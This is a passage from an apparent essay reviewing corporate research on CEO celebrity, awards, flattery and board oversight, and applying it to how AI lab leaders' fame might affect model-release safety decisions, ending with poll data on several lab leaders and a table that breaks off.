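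The accounting results are more worrying. A company can shift income or costs between quarters to reach a target, and one sign of this is profit that matches analysts' median forecast to the cent unusually often. Such exact matches became 3.7 percentage points more frequent after an executive's first award, and about 10 points more frequent in total for executives with at least four. These estimates compare executives with their own records before the award, so a lifelong habit of manipulating earnings can't explain them. Five or more years after their last award, winners were more likely than other executives to report a loss. Malmendier and Tate suggest that winners had inflated earnings to keep up a star's performance for as long as they could. This, like the less cautious accounting that followed media awards, is relevant to how a lab might report its own safety tests.

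### What matching cannot remove

A matched comparison removes the effect of fading luck and any other difference that the researchers could measure and match. It can't remove differences that journalists noticed but that are missing from the data. A reporter may choose an executive who is charming in interviews and halfway through an ambitious expansion over an equally successful one who is neither. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse* gives the example of charisma, which could attract the press, lead to outside projects and go with volatile results even if the award had no effect. Malmendier told the magazine, with some irony, that journalists might just be good at choosing people who are about to do badly.

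The study also leaves out any benefit the awards have before they are given. Executives who hope to win may work harder for years, including the many who never win, and Malmendier and Tate say they can't calculate the net effect.

More importantly for safety, they did not measure risk-taking. An executive who is writing a memoir may take fewer gambles than before. The idea that fame distracts leaders and gives them more power fits their results better than the idea that it makes them bold.

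### Where the harm was concentrated

Malmendier and Tate measured governance with an existing index that counts the provisions in a company's charter protecting its managers from a takeover. One such provision is a staggered board, which lets shareholders replace only some of the directors each year. Another is a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase very expensive, usually by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply. A company with more of these provisions counts as more weakly governed, because managers who let the share price fall have less reason to fear that a buyer will replace them.

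The table shows how winners differed from matched non-winners in the same governance group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Takeover protections | Winners | Share returns, one year | Share returns, three years | Pay rise in award year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer (strong governance) | 68 | +11.0 points | +6.6 points | −$0.8 million |
| 8 or 9 | 81 | +0.4 points | −4.1 points | +$5.5 million |
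| 10 or more (weak governance) | 103 | −12.7 points* | −22.9 points* | +$9.4 million* |

Award-winning CEOs at weakly governed firms also accounted for the extra board seats and most of the extra book-writing. This is probably because an award raises a CEO's standing at any firm, but only a CEO who is hard to remove can use that standing to get more pay and do less work. CEOs at weakly governed firms were not more likely to win awards, so favouritism by journalists doesn't explain the pattern.

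In a post for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Malmendier and Tate recommended closer monitoring after a chief executive wins an award, which sounds sensible. They also wrote that firms with strong shareholder rights do not decline after these awards, but that claim is too strong. The strong-governance group had only 68 winners, so the margin of error on the three-year figure runs from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of about 53, which includes a loss as bad as the one at weakly governed firms. Two other statistical methods also gave mostly negative estimates for well-governed firms.

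The index also measures the threat of a takeover, not the quality of the board. A company with few takeover protections could still have a board full of directors who admire the CEO. Hayward and Hambrick found that signs of hubris were more strongly linked to premiums when boards were less vigilant, which is more direct evidence about directors.

### Removing a star

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives, famous or not. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) describes research by Taylor, who found that boards at the 500 largest American companies forced out about 2% of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. Taylor argues that the figure would be much higher if dismissals were not hard on directors personally. Directors may be friends of the chief executive, or fear for their own seats. That fear seems justified. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's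 career* (2025) reports a Swiss study of large and mid-sized American companies, in which directors who took part in a forced removal were more likely to leave the profession. Those who stayed typically lost board seats within five years, and their new seats tended to be at smaller, less prestigious companies.

Good press probably makes directors more hesitant to dismiss a chief executive. In a dissertation covering 3,648 company-years, Schepker found that boards were less likely to dismiss chief executives with less negative media reputations. Directors see little of a chief executive's work, and much of what drives a company's results is beyond the executive's control, so directors also look to outside signals such as press coverage. But if journalists give chief executives too much credit for good results, as Hayward and his co-authors argued, directors who rely on both the results and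 the coverage are counting the same evidence twice.

A company's own publicity may help protect its leader's job. Yoon, Gamache and colleagues propose that when a company features a new chief executive prominently in its press releases and on social media, analysts rate the company more highly, but the executive also receives higher pay and more outside directorships and is less likely to leave the job. Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues (2021) write in *Why do some CEOs become celebrities while others don't?* that firms do not share equally in the benefits that celebrity brings their leaders.

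The Strategic Management Society's *New study describes how employee opinion impacts CEO dismissal* reports that boards were less likely to dismiss chief executives whose employees approved of them, especially when the company was doing fairly well. The research covered 338 firms with ratings between 2010 and 2018 on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Boards may be right to weigh staff opinion, since employees often know more than directors do. But staff support can also make it hard for directors to remove a chief executive, as OpenAI's board discovered when it tried to dismiss Altman in 2023.

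However, prominence does not always protect a chief executive from dismissal. In *The Price of Prominence*, Hennig used data on more than 4,000 chief executives and an experiment based on fictional cases, and found that more extraverted leaders may face a greater risk of dismissal when performance declines. If directors see one dominant person as the cause of everything the company does, they will also blame that person for its failures. Lovelace and colleagues describe how Marissa Mayer was acclaimed when she took over Yahoo, but found that acclaim very hard to live up to as the company continued to struggle.

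These findings are easier to reconcile if fame protects leaders while results are good or ambiguous, then stops protecting them, or even backfires, once the failure is clear. No study here follows the same executives through both stages. If this pattern holds, the protection is strongest early on, when directors could still correct a mistake easily.

### Flattery from colleagues

Fame may also change what other people tell a leader. For *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed chief executives of American public companies in 2001, along with directors and senior managers who dealt with them. The final sample included 451 chief executives. The survey asked these colleagues how often in the past year they had, for example, slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight in a compliment or voiced agreement they did not fully feel. The average colleague reported more than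 three instances of each. In an interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading the company through a difficult period without mentioning that the whole industry had been recovering at the time.

The researchers measured overconfidence by how much higher chief executives rated their own judgment and leadership than their colleagues did. Executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident, although the correlation was a modest 0.24. Overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy after poor results, and the companies that kept their strategies continued to do badly.

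Heavily flattered executives heard about as much negative information on performance, competitors and strategy as other executives did. Park and colleagues think overconfident leaders explain such information away by blaming the economy or the subordinates who carried out the plan. If so, getting a worrying test result to a lab's leader would not be enough, because a leader who has heard a great deal of praise could read the result and still trust the plan.

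The study is mainly about status, which the researchers measured by board seats, elite education and membership of exclusive clubs. They also scored press praise. Executives who received more of it were more reluctant to change strategy, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery from colleagues. They conclude that coverage matters because it makes colleagues more flattering, and that executives respect the opinions of fellow executives and directors more than those of journalists. Chatterjee and Hambrick did not measure flattery, so some of the risk-taking they linked to favourable articles may have come from what colleagues said after reading them.

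The link from favourable press to flattery is the weakest part of this account. In the main model, favourable coverage did not significantly predict flattery after adjustment for status, earlier flattery and other factors. The data also come from one country and predate social media.

At companies that were performing poorly, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery of an executive eventually raised that executive's chance of dismissal by 64%. Some of the flatterers were directors of those companies.

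### Who sets the tone of a board meeting

Most researchers who study boards have to guess what directors say to one another, but Tuggle and three co-authors had transcripts from 1994 to 2015. They linked narcissistic chief executives, especially those who also chair the board, to a more positive tone about risk. They used software to rate the tone (Dolan, 2024, *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*).

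The Strategic Management Society describes how a chair can produce that tone without openly silencing anyone. The chair decides who speaks and can call first on people who like the proposal. The chair can also choose which outside experts to invite and where to meet, since directors may be more agreeable at a tropical location in winter. Over time, a chief executive can also influence who joins the board. INSEAD Knowledge reports research in which narcissistic chief executives favoured new directors with personalities like their own. Such a board can meet every formal test of independence and still be inclined to agree with the chief executive because its members have similar personalities.

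The 88 companies in the study came from a pool of more than 1,900, and firms with usable transcripts may be unusual. Software can rate the tone of a discussion but not its quality, and directors might sound positive because the proposal was good. Indirect measures of narcissism, such as photographs and relative pay, may also mislead. Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business instead used personality ratings from directors who had worked closely with the chief executive. Earlier studies had led them to expect mostly negative links with company outcomes, but they did not find that pattern.

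The study examined narcissism rather than celebrity, so it does not show that fame changes board discussions. But it does show how a chief executive who chairs the board could use fame in them. An admired leader who controls the agenda has the directors' goodwill and can decide how long they spend on objections.

### The press as a check

The press also exposes what companies would rather hide. According to Malmendier and Tate's summary, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales studied Russia and concluded that coverage pushes managers to reverse policies that destroy value. The coverage they studied reported specific abuses of shareholders in British and American newspapers. Dyck and Zingales's earlier *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* presented evidence that media attention affects companies' environmental policies and how much controlling shareholders divert to themselves. They note that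 the press pushes managers towards whatever the public finds acceptable, which may not be what makes shareholders richest. The environmental result is more relevant to AI safety because pollution, like a dangerous model, mostly harms people who own no shares in the company.

Reporters miss a lot, though. In an interview quoted in Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* (2007), the accounting professor Gregory Miller said the press had uncovered about a third of the accounting frauds he studied before anyone else. That is impressive for people without access to the books, but the other two-thirds came to light some other way.

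A reporter also has to be free to publish. *Who Captures The Power of The Pen?* compares Chinese newspapers under state control with market-oriented ones. The market-oriented papers' articles were more critical and more accurate, and only they had a significant effect on how companies were governed. UNSW BusinessThink's *Can the press be a sheriff of the boardroom?* describes a case from 2008, when the dairy company Sanlu sold contaminated baby formula that made 294,000 babies ill and killed six. Censors kept state media journalists from reporting it before the Beijing Olympics, and a market-oriented newspaper broke the story only after the Games.

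American technology reporters face no such censorship, but they depend on access. A journalist who needs another interview with a lab's leader has a reason to be gentle, and a lab can choose which journalists try a new model early. Coverage that relies on what the company supplies is therefore less likely to act as a check than coverage based on documents, former employees or outside testing.

Even hostile coverage may change less than it seems to. Bednar (2008), in *How symbolic action affects the media as a governance mechanism*, examined how companies respond to press scrutiny by making their boards more independent on paper. They appoint directors who have no formal ties to the company but may still be socially close to its chief executive. The coverage then improves. In *Watchdog or lapdog?*, Bednar describes such changes as largely symbolic and examines how the better press may affect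 the chief executive's job security, pay and board. Press scrutiny can therefore end up protecting the chief executive. To avoid this, reporters would have to ask whether the new directors had ever overruled the chief executive, not just count them.

Whether publicity restrains a leader or protects them from scrutiny seems to depend largely on what the coverage is about. If a newspaper reports that a lab released a model before finishing a test, directors and regulators have something specific to ask about. An admiring profile of the leader's conscience gives them nothing similar to ask about, and may make their usual questions feel rude. A leader can receive both kinds of coverage in the same week, so the amount of attention is a poor guide to how closely anyone is watching.

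Ferraro found that bad results attract more coverage than other results, and that the difference is greater when the chief executive is a woman or came from outside the firm. Most of the best-known AI lab leaders are male founders, so this evidence suggests they would get less coverage for the same bad result than a woman or an outside hire would.

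## Whether findings about financial risk carry over to AI safety

When an acquisition goes wrong, the buyer's shareholders lose most of the money, but many of the people harmed by an unsafe AI model may have no connection with the lab that released it. The closest corporate evidence therefore comes from studies of pollution, workplace injuries, dangerous products and lawbreaking. Very few of these studies measure celebrity. Most measure overconfidence or narcissism, which often accompany fame but also exist without it, so these studies cover only part of how praise might lead to harm.

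### Pollution after an award

*Moral Licensing at the Top* (Bouwman and Indriawan, 2025), the closest study of celebrity itself, examines how much American companies polluted after their chief executives won prestigious awards. It covers 1,405 listed companies from 2005 to 2022, with 239 award winners. Three-quarters of the awards came from Ernst & Young, Forbes and Fortune, and none was for environmental performance. The study measures pollution by the estimated cost of the damage done by a company's air pollutants, from carbon dioxide to mercury, including those its suppliers emit.

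After an award, a company's air pollution was about 14% higher than its own record and the trend at other companies would predict. A second version of the method, better suited to awards that fall in different years, put the increase at 53%. The average company causes $32.9 million of damage a year, so these estimates imply an extra $4.6 million or $17.5 million. A few heavy polluters raise that average, however, and the median company causes only about $2 million. Because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The increase first became significant in the year after the award and lasted for up to five years.

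Bouwman and Indriawan attribute the effect to moral licensing, the idea that people who have earned moral credit feel freer to behave badly. In one early experiment, people who had rejected sexist statements were later more likely to prefer a male candidate to a female one. They argue that success gives an executive the same sort of credit, even though a business award is not a good deed.

Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the increase. They expected a smaller effect among women, citing research that women hold themselves to higher moral standards, and they found no significant increase at companies run by women. But the sample had few female winners, and the difference between companies run by men and those run by women was also not significant. Money explains at least part of the pattern. Pollution rose more where shares and options made up more of the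 executive's pay, and companies that polluted more were also more profitable. Outside pressure may also have eased. Bouwman and Indriawan cite research by David and colleagues, who found that mutual funds were more likely to side with management against shareholder proposals once a chief executive had become a star.

Some of the pollution figures are estimated from industry averages rather than measured. Growth could also explain part of the result, since journalists may favour executives whose companies are expanding, and a growing company emits more. The main analysis adjusts for revenue in one year but measures pollution in the next, so growth in between could look like laxer standards. When the researchers measured both in the same year, the effect was slightly smaller but still significant, so growth probably doesn't explain all of it. Pollution also rose by a similar percentage in service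 companies and in manufacturing, which is odd because managers in manufacturing have many more chances to cut corners on pollution.

Even so, the study links awards to harm that falls mostly on outsiders, which studies of acquisitions cannot do. Bouwman and Indriawan also cite Li and colleagues, who found more financial misconduct after chief executives won awards.

### Injuries, recalls and broken laws

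Studies of overconfidence and physical safety contradict each other. In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives, which they attribute to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions, and weaker where unions were strong and corporate governance was effective.

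Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found the opposite in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (2021). In their sample, which covered 1992 to 2015, nearly 22% of companies had an industrial accident in any given year. They counted executives as overconfident if they kept stock options they could already have cashed in at a profit, which suggests they expected the share price to keep rising. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the accident rate was 2.1 percentage points lower. Their explanation is that overconfident executives spend more on equipment and research, and newer machinery tends to be safer. The difference was much larger, at 14 to 19 percentage points, in companies short of cash or credit, where a less confident executive would probably have cut spending.

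Both results could be right, because new machines may break down less often while overworked employees hurt themselves more. But the benefit Banerjee and colleagues describe would probably not occur at an AI lab. In a factory, safety improves as a by-product of replacing worn-out equipment. A lab that spends more on computing power gets a more capable model, whose failures may be less familiar than those of the model it replaces. An overconfident lab leader might also spend generously on safety research, but the factory result gives no reason to expect it. Heavier workloads and a poor safety culture are easier to imagine at a lab rushing towards a release.

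Overconfidence is also associated with other kinds of harm. In *How CEO Hubris Affects Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility*, Tang, Qian and colleagues studied 464 chief executives at 397 large American companies from 2001 to 2010. They compared how often the business press used words such as "confident" or "optimistic" near an executive's name with how often it used words such as "cautious" or "steady". Companies whose leaders scored high did less to help employees, customers, communities and the environment, and more to harm them. Because this measure comes from the press, it may partly reflect an image that journalists created. But a study of 3,478 chief executives, described in the World Economic Forum's *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society* (2016), measured overconfidence from stock options instead and also reached an unfavourable conclusion.

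Research on chief executives and dangerous products mostly concerns narcissism. Byun and Al-Shammari (2021), in *When narcissistic CEOs meet power*, examined recalls of packaged consumer goods from 2006 to 2013 and found that young narcissistic chief executives were more likely to have recalls than older ones. The link between narcissism and recalls also depended on whether the executive's power came from a formal position or from owning shares. There is very little research on celebrity and recalls. Ewing (2025), in the undergraduate thesis *Investor Response to CEO Celebrity*, tested whether fame softens investors' reaction to a recall and found no significant effect. This finding doesn't show whether famous executives sell more dangerous products.

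Companies, like their leaders, can be famous. Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, studied large American manufacturers and found that they were more likely to break the law when they performed better than they had aimed to or than outsiders had expected. Prominence strengthened the effect of beating outsiders' expectations. Cho and colleagues similarly found that celebrity executives paid more for acquisitions after unusually good years.

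A powerful chief executive does not always make workers less safe. Researchers writing in Claims Journal (2026) compared executives who had lived through natural disasters in their formative years with others who had not. The first group's companies had almost 24% fewer work-related injuries, according to a summary on EurekAlert!, and the difference was greatest where the chief executive was powerful. The researchers suggest that weaker executives give way when their boards object to the cost of safety. This comparison has an advantage over the studies of awards, because living through a disaster as a child does not depend on business talent. If fame gives a cautious lab leader more power over an impatient board, it could make the lab safer.

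OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries* describes Canadian research in 54 organisations, based on answers from 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers. Chief executives influenced injuries largely through the people below them. At an AI lab, a leader's confidence might likewise harm safety mostly through deadlines and through what managers think the leader wants to hear, long before anyone meets to decide on a release.

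### Who pays for a mistake, and how soon it shows

A chief executive who overpays for a company harms shareholders, who can complain, sell their shares or vote against the directors. Pollution, by contrast, often benefits shareholders. In Bouwman and Indriawan's data, 10% more air pollution was associated with a return on assets about 0.4 percentage points higher. Releasing an AI model early is similar to polluting, because the lab gains customers and attention while much of any harm falls on other people. Fewer of the people with power over the leader therefore have a reason to object, so celebrity is likely to affect risk-taking more at a lab than in an acquisition.

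The exception is an accident severe enough to ruin the leader's name. Pollock told the Academy of Management that severe misconduct by a firm with a high reputation is especially likely to become a scandal, because it violates people's expectations. If the same is true of celebrity leaders, they have more reason than obscure ones to fear a spectacular disaster, but no extra reason to fear small harms spread over many people, since people may never trace those harms to the lab.

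Investors react to an acquisition within days, and the accounts usually show within a few years whether it was a mistake. Some failures of AI models appear even faster, as when users find a way around a safeguard on the day of release. Others may take much longer to appear, as when a model helps someone with an attack that is carried out a year later, or when engineers carry a hidden flaw over into the next model. In the meantime, the leader may receive more praise. Celebrity therefore likely has a stronger effect when harms appear slowly. When they appear at once, there is no clear reason to expect its effect to differ from that in other businesses.

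Leaders also have some control over when an error becomes public. Carrier Management (2022) reports a study of 25 years of product recalls, in which new chief executives were more likely to announce a recall than those who had been in the job longer. The researchers think this is because new executives can blame their predecessors. A lab cannot take back a model that others have downloaded, but it can withdraw one that runs on its own servers, much as a manufacturer recalls a product. A leader who is famous for that model would then have to admit the mistake personally.

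### What insiders and outsiders can see

AI lab leaders should get better warnings than executives making acquisitions, which should leave less room for praise to mislead them. A lab can test a model before releasing it, and may catch it doing something dangerous in conditions where nobody gets hurt. Acquisitions have few obvious near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), because a buyer can't try out a merger in advance.

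A near miss can be taken as evidence that the model is dangerous or that the safeguards worked. An overconfident leader will more readily draw the second conclusion. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which overconfident chief executives responded significantly less to corrective feedback, which suggests that their companies are more likely to repeat mistakes. It may also matter whether the leader attributes a clean record to skill or luck. Some theorists expect successful people to become cautious to protect their gains. Chatterjee and Hambrick think success makes people bolder when they believe that results depend on skill, and lab leaders probably see safety engineering that way. No study of celebrity appears to have measured responses to near misses, so it is unknown whether near misses would strengthen or weaken celebrity's effect on risk-taking at a lab.

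Outsiders can judge an acquisition fairly well because they know the price, the target's market value and what similar companies have sold for. To judge a model release, they would need the lab's test results, knowledge of which tests it left out, and some agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Chatterjee and Hambrick cite experiments in which people were less inclined to take credit for success when others were likely to contradict them or would be watching their later performance closely. A lab leader is under less of this pressure when nobody outside the lab can check their claims.

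Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, links distracted shareholders to more workplace injuries, especially where governance was weak, which suggests that outside attention affects safety. Celebrity would therefore probably have a stronger effect at AI labs when outsiders can't see what the labs are doing, and a weaker one where independent testers can examine the model and publish their findings.

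### Founders and rivals

Most of the executives in these studies were hired, while most of the best-known lab leaders are founders. Abebe and Acharya (2022), in *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations*, argue that founders' attachment to their companies and sense of stewardship should lead to fewer environmental violations. A founder who regards the lab as a life's work may well be more careful with it than someone who expects to leave in five years. But a founder has no predecessor to blame for an unsafe model, so the recall study gives a reason to expect founders to admit errors more slowly. Founders may also hold large blocks of shares, and Byun and Al-Shammari found that the source of an executive's power matters, so ownership may not have the same effect as other kinds of authority. Because these influences may work against each other, it is unknown whether celebrity affects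 founders more than hired executives.

Pressure from rivals probably makes labs take more risk, but it may make a leader's personality matter less. If every lab feels forced to release quickly, modest and vain leaders may make the same decisions. Tang and colleagues found that overconfidence was less strongly linked to harmful conduct in competitive and uncertain markets. They think this is because companies in such markets depend more on customers, employees and governments, which even overconfident executives notice. The link was stronger in large companies and in those with plenty of spare cash.

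Frontier labs face fierce competition and great uncertainty, which on this evidence should weaken the effect of celebrity. But this holds only if the people a lab depends on would punish unsafe conduct. If its investors and customers mainly want the next model sooner, depending on them won't restrain its leader. Tang, Mack and Chen found that overconfident executives did even less for social responsibility when similar companies neglected it, whereas narcissistic executives tended to do the opposite of their peers. A narcissistic lab leader might therefore invest in safety to stand out from careless rivals, while an overconfident one would join them. On balance, competition probably weakens the effect of celebrity, except where every lab is cutting back on safety.

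### An invented release decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A leader must decide whether to release a model now or wait for more tests. Releasing it now brings a benefit of 3, in whatever units the leader cares about, and an accident would cause a loss of 100 for the leader and the lab. The leader releases the model if the benefit, plus any damage to the leader's image from falling behind, is greater than the perceived probability of an accident multiplied by the total loss. The true probability is 4%. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

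| Situation | For release | Against release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader estimates the probability correctly | 3 | 4% × 100 = 4 | Wait |
| Praise makes the leader confident, and the estimate falls to 2.5% | 3 | 2.5% × 100 = 2.5 | Release |
| An accident would also cost the leader 50 in lost image | 3 | 2.5% × 150 = 3.75 | Wait |
| Falling behind a rival would cost the leader 1 in lost image | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2.5% × 150 = 3.75 | Release |

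Fame changes the decision three times here, although the model and its true risk stay the same. Fame can lead to more or less risk-taking, so knowing that a leader is famous is not enough to predict what the leader will do. We would also need to know what the leader believes about the odds and whether the leader fears an accident more than losing the lead.

In this case, the leader's estimate of the probability of an accident matters more than the leader's vanity. A leader in the last row who still put the probability at 4% would wait, because the expected loss would be 6 instead of 3.75. Concern for image also discourages a release only if people could find out about an accident. If an accident in the third row had just one chance in five of becoming public, the expected loss of image from it would be 10 instead of 50. The leader would then compare a gain of 3 with an expected loss of 2.75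 and release the model.

These sums leave out harm to outsiders. If an accident would cost other people 1,000, the expected harm to them is 40 at the true probability, far more than anything the leader has considered. The leader will count that harm only if something makes them, such as conscience or a law that requires the lab to pay for it. If the lab had to pay a tenth of the damage, its own loss would rise by 100, and the leader in the last row would compare 4 with 6.25 and wait.

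However, the effect of liability still depends on the leader's own estimate of the chance of an accident, so it does little to deter a leader who is sure there won't be one. If praise had cut that estimate to 1%, the expected loss would be only 2.5 even with the extra payment, and the leader would release the model.

### Explanations that do not need celebrity

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that celebrity has much to do with the risks that AI labs take. Competition seems enough to explain them, and it would put the same pressure on a lab whose chief executive was unknown. A lab that waits may lose customers and engineers to a rival, and then the investment it needs to train its next model.

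Financial incentives could also explain why lab leaders take safety risks, whether or not they are famous. The University of Exeter's *Awarding stocks to CEOs can increase workplace misconduct* describes research linking stock options for chief executives to more violations of health, safety and labour rules. People who own part of a fast-growing lab can become very rich if it succeeds, and their losses are limited if it fails.

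Some leaders also sincerely believe that they should move fast. If they think powerful AI is coming anyway, and that a careless lab will build it unless a careful one gets there first, hurrying can seem responsible. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will think that every month of delay means more deaths. These beliefs may be mistaken, but leaders can hold them without public praise. Several lab founders made their boldest bet, starting the lab, before the wider public had heard of them, which is hard to explain if fame makes them bold.

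The best reply is that celebrity may amplify these causes without replacing any of them. Any lab that falls behind a rival loses business, but falling behind is a personal humiliation mainly for a leader whom the public expects to be first. Leaders who believe a careful lab should win the race must also judge which lab is careful, and praise is likely to make them favor their own. Park and colleagues found that executives who received more flattery tended to overrate their own judgment.

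Some of the corporate evidence is consistent with the idea that fame makes an existing temptation harder to resist. Pollution rose more after an award when the winner's pay depended heavily on the share price, so the award and the financial incentive seem to have worked together. Mishina and colleagues found that prominence also strengthened the link between beating expectations and breaking the law. Neither result comes from an AI lab.

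The idea that celebrity amplifies the effect of competitive pressure can become an excuse for seeing celebrity's influence everywhere, so it is useful only if it leads to testable predictions. If it is right, the same increase in competitive pressure should lead to more risk-taking at labs with famous leaders than at labs with obscure ones, and a leader's decisions should change as their fame grows or fades. If all the labs respond alike, the sceptic is right that celebrity does not amplify the pressure.

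For now, competition, money and belief are the more likely reasons why labs take safety risks. Celebrity more plausibly explains why one lab releases a model and another waits when the arguments are evenly balanced. In the invented example, the leader's image affected the decision because the arguments for and against release were always close in strength. If the benefit of release had been 30 instead of 3, the leader would have released the model in every row of the table, famous or not.

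## Measuring lab leaders' celebrity and comparing their safety decisions

If celebrity amplifies the pressures on AI labs, labs with famous leaders should take more safety risk than others facing the same competition. Public evidence allows only rough measures of each leader's celebrity and each lab's conduct. By these measures, a leader's fame has almost no relationship to the lab's safety grade across six labs, but leaving out one little-known leader makes the relationship look strong.

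### How to score a leader

The fullest study of how executives become famous is Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues' *The push and pull of attaining CEO celebrity* (2022). It used American data from 2006 to 2010 to sort chief executives into A-list celebrities, B-list celebrities and everyone else. The data came from newspapers, broadcast television, magazines and online publications, according to McIntire's *Professor Jeff Lovelace Examines Celebrity CEOs in the Academy of Management Journal*. This range of media matters for AI because a leader whom technology websites write about every day may be unknown to people who get their news from television.

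An assessor could score a lab leader on five measures, using the same outlets and the same 12 months for every leader:

- Volume of coverage is the number of articles and broadcasts that name the leader in the headline or opening lines. Passing mentions don't count.
- For tone, two people separately rate every item that judges the leader on Chatterjee and Hambrick's scale, which runs from −2 to 2.
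- The leader's share of company coverage is the number of items about the lab that centre on the leader, divided by all items about the lab.
- Recent awards are personal honours from the past three years, the period over which Malmendier and Tate found that winners' companies did worse.
- Self-promotion covers how often the lab's press releases quote or picture the leader, and how many interviews and public posts the leader chooses to give.

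Favourable and unfavourable coverage should be totalled separately. If they were combined, a leader with 100 favourable articles and 100 critical ones would have a net tone of zero, the same as someone nobody has written about. Separate totals also show whether a famous leader is a celebrity or infamous.

A leader's share of their lab's coverage indicates how closely the public associates the lab with them, which the number of articles alone does not. Suppose two leaders each feature in 500 articles a year, but one lab gets 1,000 articles in total and the other gets 10,000. The first leader features in half of their lab's coverage and the second in only a twentieth, so directors would probably find the first much harder to replace.

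An assessor should also keep self-promotion separate from the celebrity score. Researchers use similar counts to measure narcissism, so an assessor who included self-promotion in the score could not tell celebrity from narcissism.

### Bold conduct can cause fame

Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues call their account a "push-pull" theory, in which executives push themselves into view and journalists pull in those who make good stories. In their summary for the LSE, they report that self-promotion was not enough to reach the A-list, which also took unusual personal attributes. They add that celebrity often has little or only a modest association with company performance, so a high celebrity score is weak evidence that a leader is good at the job.

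The finding that unconventional companies attract attention to their leaders complicates comparisons between labs, because a risky decision may itself make a leader famous. Suppose a leader releases a model that every rival considers too dangerous, and the press writes about little else for a month. A researcher who looks a year later will find a famous leader with a risky record, even though the fame came after the release and did not affect the leader's decisions.

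Restraint can also be unconventional. A lab that stops training while its rivals continue will get press coverage, some of it admiring. Reverse causation, where decisions bring fame, could therefore make fame look either dangerous or beneficial, depending on whether the press noticed risk-taking or restraint. To guard against this, an assessor has to date both the coverage and the decisions, and count only praise that came before the decisions.

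### Six leaders by the same measures

Opinion polls can replace a full count of articles. They measure how an audience responds to a leader, which is closer to the definition of celebrity than press coverage is. But they mostly survey the general public, while a lab leader may care more about the admiration of engineers, investors and other founders.

Elon Musk is by far the best-known AI lab leader. In a survey of 2,000 American adults in April 2026, Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) found that only 2% were unfamiliar with him, while 34% viewed him favourably and 47% unfavourably. He is more infamous than admired, but he still has more admirers than the other leaders in the survey whose figures appear below. If he listens mainly to his admirers, he may experience something much like celebrity.

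When Musk became infamous depends on the poll. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* already put his unfavourable rating at 54% in early 2025. Napolitan News Service (2026), which polled registered voters, found slightly more favourable than unfavourable views in November 2024 and June 2025. It found more unfavourable views only in June 2026, by 6 points, and even that gap is at the edge of the margin of error for samples of about 1,000.

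Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the clearest case of a celebrity becoming infamous. *Time* named him Person of the Year in 2010. By early 2025, Pew found that two-thirds of Americans viewed him unfavourably. A January 2026 poll for the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) found 34% favourable and 49% unfavourable, but the lower unfavourable figure may reflect a difference in the question as much as any recovery.

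Sam Altman is less famous than his press coverage suggests. In the April survey, Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of respondents were unfamiliar with him, 18% viewed him favourably and 28% viewed him unfavourably. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 50% were unfamiliar with Amodei, 12% viewed him favourably and 13% viewed him unfavourably. Among respondents with an opinion, the favourable share was about 39% for Altman, 42% for Musk and 48% for Amodei.

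A poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 seems to contradict this. TechSpot reports that 31% trusted Altman on AI, 30% Musk, 29% Zuckerberg and 24% Amodei. But *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives "trust" and "don't trust" shares from the same poll that add up to exactly 100% for Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. Respondents who had never heard of Amodei therefore probably had to choose "don't trust", and his low score may mostly reflect his obscurity.

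A lab's reputation is a poor measure of its leader's celebrity. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands, a month after half of Americans could not identify its chief executive, Amodei.

Product recognition roughly indicates how much each lab depends on its leader for attention. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT, while 51% had heard of Claude and the same share of xAI's Grok. ChatGPT is better known than Altman, Claude is about as well known as Amodei, and nearly twice as many people know Musk as know Grok. Musk became famous for cars and rockets before he founded xAI. Under Chatterjee and Hambrick's argument about capability cues, that fame could still raise his confidence about AI.

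Demis Hassabis has the strongest personal award, a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structures of proteins. The London launch of a biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, filled a 1,000-seat venue, although he told the audience "I am a pretty private guy" (Fortune, 2026). He is a celebrity, at least to people who follow science and technology. An assessor should record media awards separately from other awards, such as the Nobel, because Pham and colleagues got different results for the two kinds.

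*Time*'s 2025 Person of the Year issue honoured "the architects of AI" and pictured Altman, Amodei, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg together on a cover. The cover shows that all five are prominent, but it can't be used to rank them by celebrity.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely gives interviews, and only 31% of Americans in Verasight's June survey had even heard of his company. *Nature* did put him on its list of ten people who shaped science in 2025, and he is much better known in China, where DeepSeek's success was national news. His low score therefore applies only to an American audience.

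| Leader | Attention in the US | Tone | Notable honours since 2024 | Rough category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
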